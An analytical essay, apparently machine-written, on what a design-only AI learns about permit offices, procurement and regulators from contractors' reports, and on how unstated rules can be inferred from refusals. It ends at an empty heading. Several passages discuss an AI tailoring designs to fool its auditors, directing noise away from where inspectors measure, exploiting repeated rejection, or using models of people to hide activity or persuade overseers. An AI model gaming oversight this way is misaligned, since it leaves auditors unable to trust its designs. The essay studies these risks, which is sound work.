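# What implementers' reports teach a design-only AI about institutions, and whether the reports can be filtered

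## What is a design-only AI, and what do the people who build its designs report back?

A design-only AI is an AI system that produces designs or specifications but takes no action in the world itself. An implementer is a person or firm that gets a design approved, supplied and built, which involves taking the drawings to the permit office, buying the parts and hiring the crew. When something goes wrong, the implementer usually has to tell the system, because the design has to change. An implementer report is anything an implementer tells the system about how a design fared.

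Engineering already works partly like this. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026), an overview of the field, treats AI as a component of engineering work that depends on people for objectives, domain knowledge and validation. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, based a general scheme for advanced AI on the same division of labour. In his "open agency model", planning and acting stay separate, and independent monitoring of the results guides changes to the plans.

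The definition of a design-only AI restricts what the system does, but not what it knows. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, proposes an "Engineer AI" that can only create engineering devices, each with a theory of the device that allows a proof of its safety. He wants this system to know a good deal about people, because a device's safety depends on how people behave around it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor without goals of its own. Other software runs the searches and database lookups, and the predictor receives the results purely as information. This arrangement also allows the predictor to know about people.

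Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, mention limiting a capable AI's knowledge to a single domain as one way to make it less dangerous. A narrower proposal is to build an AI that is very good at designing with pumps and concrete but knows as little as possible about the people who will judge its work, or about their institutions. An institution here is a body or settled practice, such as a permit office, a purchasing rule or a regulator, that decides whether a design may go ahead.

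### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into AI that works without "human models", a term they use broadly for models of what people prefer or approve of and of how people think and behave. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, which is much broader than a design tool, but their main example is a design problem.

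Suppose a new city wants an AI to design its mass transit system, but the engineers are not certain that the AI is safe. They first run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data from a made-up city and then from stranger made-up cities. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends heavily on whether the system models people. The people auditing the designs have only their own judgement to go on, with no independent measure of what the city would want on reflection. If the system knows about transit and nothing about auditors, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also knows what auditors approve of, it may have tailored the design to win their approval, and the danger grows to the extent that a bad design that looks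 good is easier to produce than a good one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of a system's candidate designs are good and every good design passes the audit. If one bad design in ten also passes, the chance that a passing design is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the system's knowledge of the auditors raises the pass rate for bad designs to eight in ten, that chance drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%, even though the auditors work just as hard. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human models raise the mutual information between a system's outputs and the auditing process (how much one reveals about the other), which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material.

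Leaving people out only partly removes the problem. When auditors reject a flawed design, engineers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this cycle favours whatever gets past the auditors. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker, and less worrying, than the pressure inside a system that models its judges while it works. It matters more for a design-only AI than it did for their argument, because a system that receives implementers' reports works inside such a cycle and is told about each rejection.

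The same reasoning covers anything else a system might do that people would disapprove of. A good psychological model of the people involved makes it easier to hide activity, break into a secured computer or persuade overseers, because it predicts what those people will overlook. Engineers might also have a correct theory of safe AI and still implement it badly, and Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that such a faulty system know little about human preferences. In their toy example, a plus sign is mistakenly changed to a minus in the system's objective. If the objective is about solving puzzles, the result is odd, but if it is built from human values, the system pursues the reverse of what people want. This last worry hardly applies to a tool that only draws up plans, but the worry about audits does apply, since people approve plans by looking at them.

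Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models has drawbacks. Human preferences are a rich source of information about useful behaviour. Without them, somebody has to write the task out in full, and explicit objectives tend to omit things that people care about. Some information gets in anyway, because a transit system is for people and a description of the task already reveals something about them. For some jobs, modelling people may give the best performance. Kumar and Garrabrant advise deciding early whether human modelling is a good idea, then either doing it very well or not doing it at all. A system that starts out ignorant of institutions and then collects scraps about them from building contractors ends up in between, which they advise against.

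### STEM AI and the objections to it

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a more definite version of the idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything else. The hope is to get a powerful problem solver that is much less able to deceive people.

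Hubinger does not think the training alone would make such a system safe. He expects that, in the limit, the best STEM solvers would have goals that bring them into conflict with humans, so safety depends heavily on the transparency tools. Even if the sandbox works, a model that considers only technical matters could still create another model that considers other things.

Hubinger's larger, strategic objection is that STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Its safety comes from never thinking about humans, but aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. The world might therefore get powerful new technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without learning more about how to make that AI safe. Hubinger allows that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could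 be worth having on their own. He also suggests using the system to work on whole-brain emulation, which might help with alignment, though he is unsure how far that would work.

For a town that wants clean water, this objection matters less than getting approval to build. Predicting how a protein folds requires no permit, but a waterworks needs approval from several offices before construction can begin. A design-only AI that knows nothing about those offices will keep producing designs that have trouble getting approved.

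Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised a different objection, that avoiding human models gives up useful oversight. If people want to supervise how a system reasons, and not only what it produces, they have to give feedback on the reasoning, and the system will probably learn about the people in order to satisfy them. Shah thinks such oversight could make AI much safer. In a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, he accepted that the feedback would give the system more information about humans. He guessed that it might multiply that information by ten for a physics task (he said he had made the number up), but add perhaps 1% for sales or marketing, which already involve a lot of information about people. He also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of humans, because one that had goals and was far more intelligent than humans would have reason to find out about the people around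 it and could do so quickly.

Garrabrant's own reasons had shifted by then, and he now put most weight on how easy it was to draw a line. An overseer might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or people. It seemed close to hopeless to him to tell whether a system is modelling people for honest purposes or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and would not have put resources into the alternative, though he was happy to see AI steered towards physics and engineering and away from sales.

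For a design-only AI, Garrabrant's line seems to me-free of dispute only while the work gives the system no people to think about.

An overseer can enforce a ban on reasoning about people as long as the task doesn't involve them, but implementers' reports bring people into the task. Both sides rest on argument, and no published experiment tests the whole arrangement, in which a designer ignorant of institutions sends designs to a building site and receives reports back. The general-purpose language models of 2026 would be poor subjects for such an experiment because they have already been trained on much of the internet, including planning codes.

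### Learning without training

A subject left out of a model's training can still reach the model through its input. Training makes lasting changes to the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. In-context learning uses information in the model's current input and leaves the parameters unchanged. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) repeats the usual example, in which a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and the model then translates a new word correctly. Researchers first showed the effect systematically in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this kind of learning as "ephemeral and memoryless", in contrast to further training. The input does not have to consist of worked examples. *Nested Learning* (2025) applies the term to learning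 from any given context, and *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark, focuses on cases where the model has to reason with new knowledge supplied in the input. A design-only AI learns in this way when it reads a contractor's account of a refused permit.

The operator decides how long the information stays. They may keep old reports in the input, or reset the system to a fixed earlier state so that it keeps nothing from past tasks. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) suggested such resets for narrow specialist systems in general, though the engineering AI he sketched also keeps a catalogue of its past designs and learns from it.

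### A pumping station

A hypothetical town needs to lift 60 litres of drinking water a second to a tank 45 metres uphill. Its engineers give a design-only AI the flow, the height, a site plan and the details of the power supply. The developers trained the system on hydraulics, electrical engineering and materials, but left out planning law, purchasing rules and the rest of town government. The system calculates that lifting the water takes about 26 kilowatts (density times gravity times flow times height), or about 35 with a pump that is 75% efficient. Its design has two electric pumps, one of them a spare, a diesel generator for power cuts and a new type of disinfection unit.

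The town's contractor is the implementer. She applies for a permit and reports back that the permit office denied it because the generator was too loud at the nearest house. Her report contains a named reason, the requirement that the design failed. If she had written only that the office turned the design down, the system would have received a bare refusal, a rejection with no reason given.

The system can revise the design once the reason is in its input. The site plan puts the generator 28 metres from the house. The manufacturer rates it at 75 decibels at 7 metres, and outdoors the sound of a small source falls by about 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so about 63 decibels reach the house. Moving the generator to the far side of the plot, 56 metres away, takes off another 6 decibels, and a heavier enclosure takes off 15 more, leaving about 42. The contractor submits the new drawings,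 the office grants the permit, and she reports that as well.

The station is now quieter, and the system has information that was in neither its training nor the engineers' request: somebody can stop a design that works, noise at a house is a ground for stopping it, and a design at 42 decibels was accepted where one at 63 was not. Suppose the office applies a night-time limit of 45 decibels. That limit is an institutional constraint, a limit on a design that comes from an institution and not from physics, since a louder station would pump water up the hill just as well. It is also an unstated rule, a constraint that affects outcomes but that nobody told the system about. After one loop the system cannot be sure of the figure, or even that the rule concerns decibels and not distance from the house.

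Then the supplier can't get the specified pump in time and substitutes another model. The tender for the control equipment fails because only one firm can meet the specification and the town's rules require competing bids. The water regulator objects to the disinfection unit because no laboratory has tested it. Each time, the contractor reports the problem in a few lines and the system changes the design. It recalculates the pipework for the substitute pump, loosens the specification so that other firms can bid, and replaces the disinfection unit with one that has been tested.

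The people at the permit office and the regulator are auditors in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, and each report passes a little of their judgement to the system. So far this has improved the station. But a system that knew where the inspectors put their sound meter could also satisfy them by directing the noise at a different house. The town might respond with a filter, a person or program that removes or rewrites parts of a report before the system sees it. But if the filter removes the word "noise", the system no longer knows what to fix. What does the system learn from this loop about the institutions that judge its designs, and can anyone filter that out and still get the station built?

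## What does each kind of report reveal about an institution?

The contractor at the pumping station reported four kinds of problem: a denied permit, a substituted pump, a failed tender and a regulator's objection. Each report contains technical details the system needs to change the drawings. It also contains information about who decides, by what procedure, with how much discretion and how fast. Real institutions produce documents of all four kinds, or close equivalents. Officials write them for human applicants and bidders, so they show what information an implementer has before deciding what to pass on.

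### Permit denials

Article 35 of *The Town and Country Planning (Development Management Procedure) (England) Order 2015* (2015), as it stood in June 2026, requires a local planning authority that refuses planning permission to state its full reasons "clearly and precisely". The authority must also list every policy and proposal relevant to the decision in the development plan (the area's adopted planning document), and explain whether and how it worked with the applicant to solve problems. *The Town and Country Planning (Development Management Procedure) (Wales) Order 2012* (2012) also requires full reasons. *The Planning (General Development Procedure) Order (Northern Ireland) 2015* (2015) has a shorter requirement to state "the reasons".

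Suppose the pumping station were in England. The refusal notice might cite the generator's noise at the nearest house and a numbered policy on neighbours' living conditions. The system needs only the detail about noise to fix the design. The policy reference also reveals that a written plan exists, that the authority judges buildings against it, and that it probably contains other numbered policies. If a minister has restricted the grant of permission, or a government department has said that the authority should refuse it, the notice must give details of that too. If a report repeats those details, the system learns of a second decision-maker that it could not have discovered by changing the generator.

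Dates also reveal something about an institution. The judgment in *Gluck v SSHCLG* (2020), an English planning case, lists how long an authority has to decide an application: 8 weeks for smaller developments, 13 for major ones and 16 for those that need an environmental impact assessment. A contractor gives the system a rough idea of this timetable just by dating her messages.

American law on mobile phone masts treats a refusal and the reasons for it separately. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires a locality that refuses a mast to do so in writing and to support the decision with substantial evidence in a written record. Justia's *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell* (2015) summarises the case that tested this duty. The city council of Roswell, Georgia, held a public hearing on T-Mobile's proposed mast on residential land. Members raised concerns about its effect on the area and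 voted unanimously against it. Two days later the city sent a letter announcing the denial and promising minutes of the hearing. It published the detailed minutes 26 days after the letter.

The Supreme Court ruled against the city, six to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell*, the Court held that a locality must give its reasons in writing but may put them outside the denial letter, as long as they are clear enough and reach the applicant at essentially the same time as the letter. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell, Georgia* (2015) adds that the reasons need not be elaborate, only clear enough for a court to review.

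An implementer in T-Mobile's position could have sent two very different reports. On the day the letter arrived, she could report only that the council had refused. Four weeks after the hearing, she could also report specific reasons and a record of the council members' objections. The unanimous vote wouldn't help anyone redesign the mast, but it is good evidence of whether the council would approve a slightly shorter one.

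Some procedural rules appear in reports only after an applicant has failed repeatedly. The San Francisco Department of Building Inspection's page *Resubmit plans for a building permit application* states that plans needing three rounds of comments, revisions and resubmissions go to a supervisor, who works with staff and the applicant to address the comments. The rule is public, but a system trained without city procedures would first encounter it in a report after the third round. The report's technical details about beams or drains would not explain why a new person was involved. If that person were easier to satisfy than the original reviewer, the system would also have evidence for a lesson nobody wants it to apply, that a third failure can be useful.

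### Substituted parts

A substitution report can be one line long: the specified pump won't arrive until March, so the contractor has fitted another model. Its technical content is the new pump's flow, dimensions and power demand. How much it reveals about an institution depends on who agreed to the swap.

US federal construction contracts have long included a clause called "Material and Workmanship". It treats a brand name in the specification as a standard of quality, and lets the contractor use a different product if the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, judges it equal. So "we fitted another model" may describe a choice the contractor made alone, or one that an official approved after comparing two data sheets. A report that mentions the approval reveals that somebody has the power to decide what counts as equal, but probably not how similar the two products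 had to be.

Drug regulators examine suppliers as well as products, and a problem with a supplier can block approval of a drug even when nobody has criticised its formula. Sobi (2026), a Swedish drug company, announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declined to approve one of its products and wanted more data on manufacturing and on the contract facilities involved. The FDA had already refused a leukaemia drug from Xspray, another Swedish company, more than once for similar reasons. Kansteiner (2026) reported in August, in *Xspray's Dasynoc approval bid foiled again by FDA's manufacturer concerns*, that the latest refusal came less than a year after the FDA had turned down an earlier resubmission.

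These refusals over a supplier aren't substitutions, but they show why an implementer might have to change supplier even when the design is sound. They aren't rare. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* covers 260 applications to register HIV drugs for use in poorer countries, about which the FDA sent 172 refusal letters. Facility inspections made up 20% of the reasons, more than twice the share for bioequivalence (whether a copy of a drug acts in the body like the original). Of the 95 applications that received a first letter, 42 received a second, and one received six.

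A design-only AI that heard "the regulator has a problem with the factory" could infer that the regulator approves the factory as well as the formula. If it heard only "we have changed factory", it could not tell whether the reason was a failed inspection, a late delivery or a cheaper quote. The contractor's own profit on the new part is even less likely to be reported.

### Failed and lost tenders

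Procurement can stop a design in two ways. At the pumping station, the town was the buyer and the tender failed. The contractor stated the institutional rule outright in her report because she couldn't explain the failure without mentioning competing bids. In other projects, the implementer bids to build the system's design and loses to someone else's design.

*Postaward debriefing of offerors* (2026), a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, entitles a losing bidder for a US federal contract to a debriefing if it asks in writing within three days of hearing about the award. The debriefing may be oral or written, and should take place within five days of the request if possible. The agency must at least tell the bidder what significant weaknesses it found in the proposal, the price and technical rating of both the bidder and the winner, the ranking of all bidders if it made one, and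 a summary of why the winner won. If the agency is buying a commercial product, it must also name the make and model.

The weaknesses are mostly technical content, but the prices and ratings show how the agency judges bids. In an invented example, the implementer bid $9 million and got the better technical rating, but lost to a bid of $7.5 million. If price and rating were all that counted, the agency valued the difference in quality at less than $1.5 million. This gives the system an upper limit on what the agency will pay for a better design, which a second lost bid could lower.

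The make and model also let the system look up the winning product and see which features the buyer was willing to do without.

The regulation bars the agency from making point-by-point comparisons with other proposals and from disclosing trade secrets, confidential manufacturing methods, rivals' cost breakdowns or the names of people who gave references on a bidder's past work. The report that reaches the system therefore gives the agency's verdict on one design in some detail, but only scores for the others.

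Many implementers will have less than this to pass on. Under *Preaward debriefing of offerors* (2026), a firm that the agency excluded before the award also has three days to request a debriefing, and if it misses the deadline, the agency need not give it any debriefing. The text quoted by SamSearch (2026), a procurement website, also allows the contracting officer to refuse an early debriefing for compelling reasons. Defence buyers have a firmer duty. CustomsMobile's *Postaward debriefing of offerors* (2026) reproduces a rule that requires them to give a debriefing on request for awards of $15 million or more.

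These rules are changing. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* says that interim texts, called deviations, are standing in for each part of the regulation until formal rules replace them. According to the FAR Council's *You Said, We Did*, the council has published proposed rules for four of twelve groups of changes. One proposal, from June 2026, would give some firms that protest to the agency a redacted copy of the document explaining its choice. Greenberg Traurig's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) notes that a debriefing may not have included this document. Under that rule, an implementer who complained could get a much more revealing report than one who accepted the loss.

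### Regulatory objections

The FDA's refusals to approve drugs are the richest public collection of regulatory objections with stated reasons. When the agency decides it can't approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The agency uses the letter to set out its analysis of the data and the specific deficiencies it found, according to the FDA's public database, *Complete Response Letters*. The letter may also explain what further data could support approval.

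For decades the FDA treated these letters as confidential. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, about applications from 2020 to 2024. That September it released another 89 and promised to publish future letters promptly, but it hasn't done so consistently. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the agency paused publication in April 2026 after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug manufacturer, confirmed the pause in July, and resumed a few days later. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have paused publication again, but it still posted two letters that it sent later that month.

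One of the two concerned ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics, and people reported the same objection to it differently. MarketWatch's *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (2026) reports the technical objection, that the company has to prove the drug helps people live longer. According to Hobbs (2026) in *Watchdog Wednesday*, Summit's announcement added that no approved treatment in this setting had shown a statistically significant survival benefit. Hobbs reads this as a hint that the agency had changed its standard. Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, wrote instead that the agency had refused to overlook the drug's initial failure to extend survival.

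All three accounts would lead a design-only AI to seek better survival data, but they would teach it different things about the regulator. From Summit's version, it might conclude that the FDA sets standards no competitor has met. Gardner's wording suggests that the FDA could have accepted the missed result and chose not to. An AI that believes the standard is negotiable has a reason to work on the argument in its next application as well as on the drug.

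### Stated reasons and operative reasons

Even if nobody is lying, the reason given for a decision may not be the operative reason, meaning the one without which the decision would have gone the other way.

The length of the FDA's letters is one cause. A study of 61 letters, described below, found 687 separate deficiencies, or about eleven per letter. Some would have blocked approval alone, and the agency might have let others pass if they had been the only ones. The company has to guess which deficiencies would have blocked approval alone, and so does an AI system that reads the company's report.

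Legal duties to give reasons can also affect which reasons officials choose, because officials who expect an appeal want grounds that will survive it. The Telecommunications Act bars localities from refusing a mast because of the environmental effects of radio emissions that comply with federal limits. A council whose voters fear radiation therefore has a motive to cite the mast's appearance instead. A system that designed around that stated reason would disguise the mast as a pine tree, and the council might well refuse that too. Nothing in the published summaries suggests that Roswell's council cited appearance to hide a concern about radiation.

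A refusal may also depend on the discretion of the official who handles the case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public have too many cases, too little time and rules too vague to settle everything. To cope, he argued, they develop routines that become the policy the public actually meets. A plan reviewer with forty files may read closely only the ones that neighbours have complained about. The noise limit at the pumping station could be real, and the refusal could still have depended on a complaint from the nearest house. "Too loud" would then be a true but incomplete reason, because a louder generator might be approved on a street where nobody complains.

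Sometimes there may be no hidden objection behind a delay. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a 1960s federal programme meant to create jobs in Oakland, California, through public works. In *Implementation* (1973), they counted 30 decision points and 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. Most of those involved supported its aims, but it still stalled. The number of agreements explains much of this. If each of the 70 had a 99% chance of being reached, independently of the others, the chance of reaching them all would be slightly less than half. At 95% each, it would be about 3%. An implementer who reports that "the city is blocking us" may be describing a long chain of mostly willing people, and an AI that searches for a hidden objection would then be searching for something that doesn't exist.

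A regulator's refusal can be recorded as a company's withdrawal. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers 272 new active substances that the regulator, Health Canada, considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. Fifteen were not approved at first. Companies had withdrawn most of these submissions, eleven of them after Health Canada found deficiencies that would have ruled out approval, and it generally published few or no details about those eleven. European regulators publish more about refused and withdrawn applications, but they redact and edit the documents, and *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* warns that these may not capture every factor behind a decision.

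### What implementers leave out

Everything so far assumes that the implementer passes on what the institution told her. Drug companies' press releases give some idea of how wrong that assumption can be, because they report a regulator's decision to people who, until recently, could not read the regulator's letter.

Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), most of them FDA staff, had access to both the FDA's letters and the companies' press releases. They studied all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters and press releases into separate statements, sorted these into seven subject areas and checked which ones matched. Their test was fairly generous, since a press release statement counted as a match if it covered the same issue as a statement in the letter.

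The releases matched 93 of the 687 reasons (14%), or about one and a half of the eleven reasons in an average letter. The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015), a post from the journal that published the study, adds that 11 of the letters led to no press release and that 13 releases matched nothing in the letter. So for 24 of the 61 refusals, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release.

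Karst and Torrente (2015), two lawyers who write for a drug industry blog, attacked the study in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*. They pointed out that it didn't indicate how many of the 687 reasons were material, meaning important enough for investors to care. They also noted that the FDA had wanted to publish the letters for years, and suggested that the study its staff wrote was advocacy.

The materiality objection is fair against the 14% figure, since a company has no obvious duty to tell the stock market about a misprinted label. It is weaker against the study's other figures. The FDA asked for a new clinical trial in 32 letters, and only 19 of the companies mentioned it, though a new trial can take years. AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge* covers the same study, in which seven letters cited higher death rates among patients taking the drug and one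 press release mentioned this. If companies had mostly been leaving out trivia, they should have disclosed a much larger share of the statements about safety and efficacy than of the rest. The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015) reports that they disclosed 16% of the statements about efficacy and 15% of those about safety.

A later study found that companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage of the FDA process. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters in which the agency declined to begin a full review. Companies disclosed 16 of the letters and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal.

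None of these percentages applies to a contractor who reports to a design tool. Companies write press releases for investors, while their own scientists read the whole letter. The contractor wants a design that will pass, so she has good reason to report the noise problem accurately. She has less reason to mention that she filed the application late or that the substitute pump earns her a better margin. The audience made some difference even among drug companies. In 33 cases, the company mentioned the letter in both a press release and a filing with the US financial regulator, and in seven of those the filing contained more information from the letter than the press release did.

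A system that receives only the implementer's account would find it hard to separate the permit office's habits from hers. If she blames the office for every delay, the system will infer that the office is slow, even if it isn't. This can happen even before the town installs its own filter.

| Type of report | What it can state | What the system can infer | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
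| Permit denial | The requirement the design failed and, in England, the relevant policies | Who decides, whether a council votes, how long a decision takes, when a supervisor steps in | How closely anyone read the file; objections the law doesn't allow |
| Vendor substitution | The old part, the new part and the difference in performance | Who may accept an equal product; whether approval also covers the factory | Whether delivery, price, an inspection or the contractor's profit drove the change |
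| Failed procurement | Weaknesses, prices, ratings, ranking, sometimes the winning model | How the buyer trades price against quality; whether it insists on competing bids | Detailed comparisons with rival designs, rivals' costs, who gave references |
| Regulatory objection | The deficiencies and the data that might cure them | What evidence the regulator insists on and where it might bend | Which deficiency was decisive; whatever the company left out |

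## How can refusals reveal a rule that nobody stated?

The permit office denied the pumping station at 63 decibels and approved it at 42. If the office was applying a noise limit, these two reports show that the limit is at least 42 decibels and below 63. With enough reports like these, the system could work out the exact figure without anyone at the office stating it.

To infer an unstated rule, the system keeps a list of candidate rules that would explain the outcomes so far. It then produces a design that would be approved under some candidates and denied under others. The implementer's report eliminates the candidates that predicted the wrong outcome, or makes them less likely. The next revision tests the remaining candidates.

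### Ruling out candidates

Suppose the system starts again with no reports, and the limit could be any whole number of decibels from 30 to 93. That makes 64 candidates, all equally likely. The office applies its limit mechanically, and the contractor reports only yes or no. The most informative first design produces 62 decibels at the nearest house, because half of the candidates would allow that and half would forbid it. The true limit is 45, so the office denies the design and 32 candidates remain. It also denies the next one, at 46 decibels, which leaves 16. It then approves designs at 38, 42, 44 and 45 decibels, which reduces the candidates to eight, four, two and one.

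No strategy can guarantee identifying the right candidate in fewer than six designs. Six yes-or-no answers have 64 possible combinations, one for each candidate, but five have only 32. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, states more generally that identifying one of N candidates takes at least log₂ N answers. He studies the strategy used here, which always chooses the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly.

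Noise limits have a natural order, so a design in the middle always splits them evenly, but Nowak points out that candidate rules without an order may have no even split. In an extreme case, a design involves three choices with four options each, and the office will accept only one of the 64 combinations. Each denial eliminates a single combination, so the system might need 63 denials to be sure of the answer.

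One denial that clearly states its reason can end either search. If the contractor writes that the limit at the nearest house is 45 decibels, the system has nothing left to work out. Vaguer reasons help less. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculated how the difficulty of finding a hidden sequence of correct steps depends on the feedback. They had mathematical solutions in mind, but the calculation also applies to the three design choices.

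| What the report contains | How the difficulty grows | Three choices, four options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole design passes | Options to the power of choices | 64 |
| Which choice is the first to fail | Options times choices | 12 |
| The correct option for the first failed choice | Choices | 3 |
| The complete acceptable design | Constant | 1 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it gives proportions, not exact numbers of designs. The largest saving comes from learning which choice failed, even without learning how to fix it, as with the report "The generator is too loud."

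An implementer who can't get reasons might still ask smaller questions. In research on constraint acquisition, a program learns the rules of a problem such as a timetable by asking a user about examples. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the user gives only yes-or-no answers about complete examples, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Its algorithm asks about parts of an example instead. After each rejection, the number of questions it needs to find the variables responsible grows only logarithmically with the example's size, and it can skip this search if the user names the violated constraint.

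The contractor could do something similar by asking a planning officer about the generator alone before she submits the full drawings. A yes would not settle much, because the officer might still refuse every full design that includes the generator. Similarly, in the algorithm of Bessiere and colleagues, the user can accept a part even when no acceptable whole contains it.

### Weighing uncertain refusals

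Most refusals don't rule out any explanation with certainty. Suppose two explanations of the first denial were equally likely beforehand. One is that the office has a noise limit and denies 90% of designs this loud. The other is that it has no limit and denies a loud design only when a neighbour complains, which happens 30% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the outcome under that explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the noise limit and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for complaints, so the probability of a noise limit is now 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

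A denial of an equally loud design elsewhere in town would raise the probability of a noise limit to 0.9, because each denial triples the odds. An approval would divide the odds by seven, because it has a 10% chance if there is a noise limit and a 70% chance if complaints caused the first denial. After one denial and one approval, the probability of a noise limit would be 0.3.

These figures assume the outcomes are independent. If the contractor sends the same drawings back to the same officer, a second denial adds very little evidence, since whatever caused the first probably caused the second.

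Uncertainty also makes the search longer. A system needs about log₂ n / (1 − h) answers to find one item in an ordered list of n when each answer has the same chance of being wrong, where h is the entropy of an error, a measure in bits of how unpredictable the errors are. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) restates this known result. If 10% of answers are wrong, h is about 0.47, and a search that would take six designs without errors takes about eleven. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers unequal error rates. If the office denies 90% of designs above its limit and 30% of those below it, each report provides about 0.3 bits, and finding one rule among 64 takes about 20 designs. Both totals are rough because the formulas are most accurate for long lists.

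All of this assumes that the system chooses designs for what they will reveal. A contractor wants designs that will pass, and the two aims conflict. Moving the pumping station's generator and giving it a heavier enclosure was the safest way to get a permit, but it did not show whether the office limits decibels or requires a minimum distance.

To separate these rules, the system could leave the generator at its original 28 metres and specify an enclosure that cuts the noise by 21 decibels, which also gives 42 decibels at the house. If the office approved that design, it could not be requiring more than 28 metres. But nobody will submit such a design once the town has its permit. In the search through 64 limits, the town would have stopped at the third design, the first one approved, with eight candidates left. A very cautious contractor who began with a station at 30 decibels would eliminate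 no candidates, because that design would pass under all of them.

### Testing a rule before adopting it

Named reasons shorten the search, but a system that adopts every reason it receives may adopt a false one and then never produce the design that would expose the mistake. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, October 2026) describes an algorithm, TRACE, that is meant to avoid this. In the paper's model, a user has K hidden requirements, all of which appear on a list of H candidates. The system proposes something and receives a sentence or two in response, but never a score.

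TRACE begins with no adopted rules. It picks a candidate from the list and produces proposals that obey both the candidate and any rules already adopted. If a response contradicts one of those rules, TRACE sets the candidate aside. If the candidate survives a fixed number of proposals, TRACE adopts it and goes on to the next.

The algorithm has two versions. The falsification version checks only whether a response contradicts the rules under test. The identification version also looks for the name of a violated requirement and moves any it finds to the front of the queue, though that requirement must still pass the same test as any other candidate. Suppose TRACE is testing the rule that a user wants films from the 1980s. The response "I wanted something from the 90s" refutes that rule and names a better one, while "I wanted a comedy" names a missing requirement without contradicting the rule.

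Without names, TRACE has to pick candidates at random. Each true rule has at least a 1 in H chance of being the next pick, so the chance of missing it N times in a row is at most (1 − 1/H)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−N/H). N has to grow in proportion to H to keep that chance small.

Names make failed tests useful. When TRACE tests a wrong candidate and a response contradicts it, the response reveals a missing true rule with probability at least p_ext (the "extraction" probability). Finding one true rule therefore takes about 1/p_ext failed tests, and finding all K takes about K/p_ext, however long the list is.

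With 64 candidates, three true rules and an extraction probability of 0.5, the comparison is 64 without names against 6 with them. These figures compare how the number of tests grows and don't predict how many either version will need. The full bounds contain other factors, which reverse the order in this case. For a 95% probability of success, the proofs guarantee that 307 tests are enough without names and 945 with them. The larger bound includes a constant of 64 that comes from the method of proof and is unrelated to the length of the list. With the other settings unchanged, the bound with names becomes the lower one only once the list reaches about 200 candidates. Both bounds are upper limits, so they don't imply that names slow the search, and in the experiments names made it much faster.

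The falsification version also needs more information than a bare refusal provides. If the office gives no reason for denying a design that obeys a 45-decibel limit, the limit may be wrong, or the design may have broken another rule. TRACE assumes the system can tell these cases apart. A system that receives only bare refusals can't, so the figure of 64 tests understates its difficulty. Three rules can be chosen from 64 in 41,664 ways, and identifying the right set would take at least 16 yes-or-no answers even if every design split the remaining possibilities as evenly as possible.

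### What TRACE achieved in experiments

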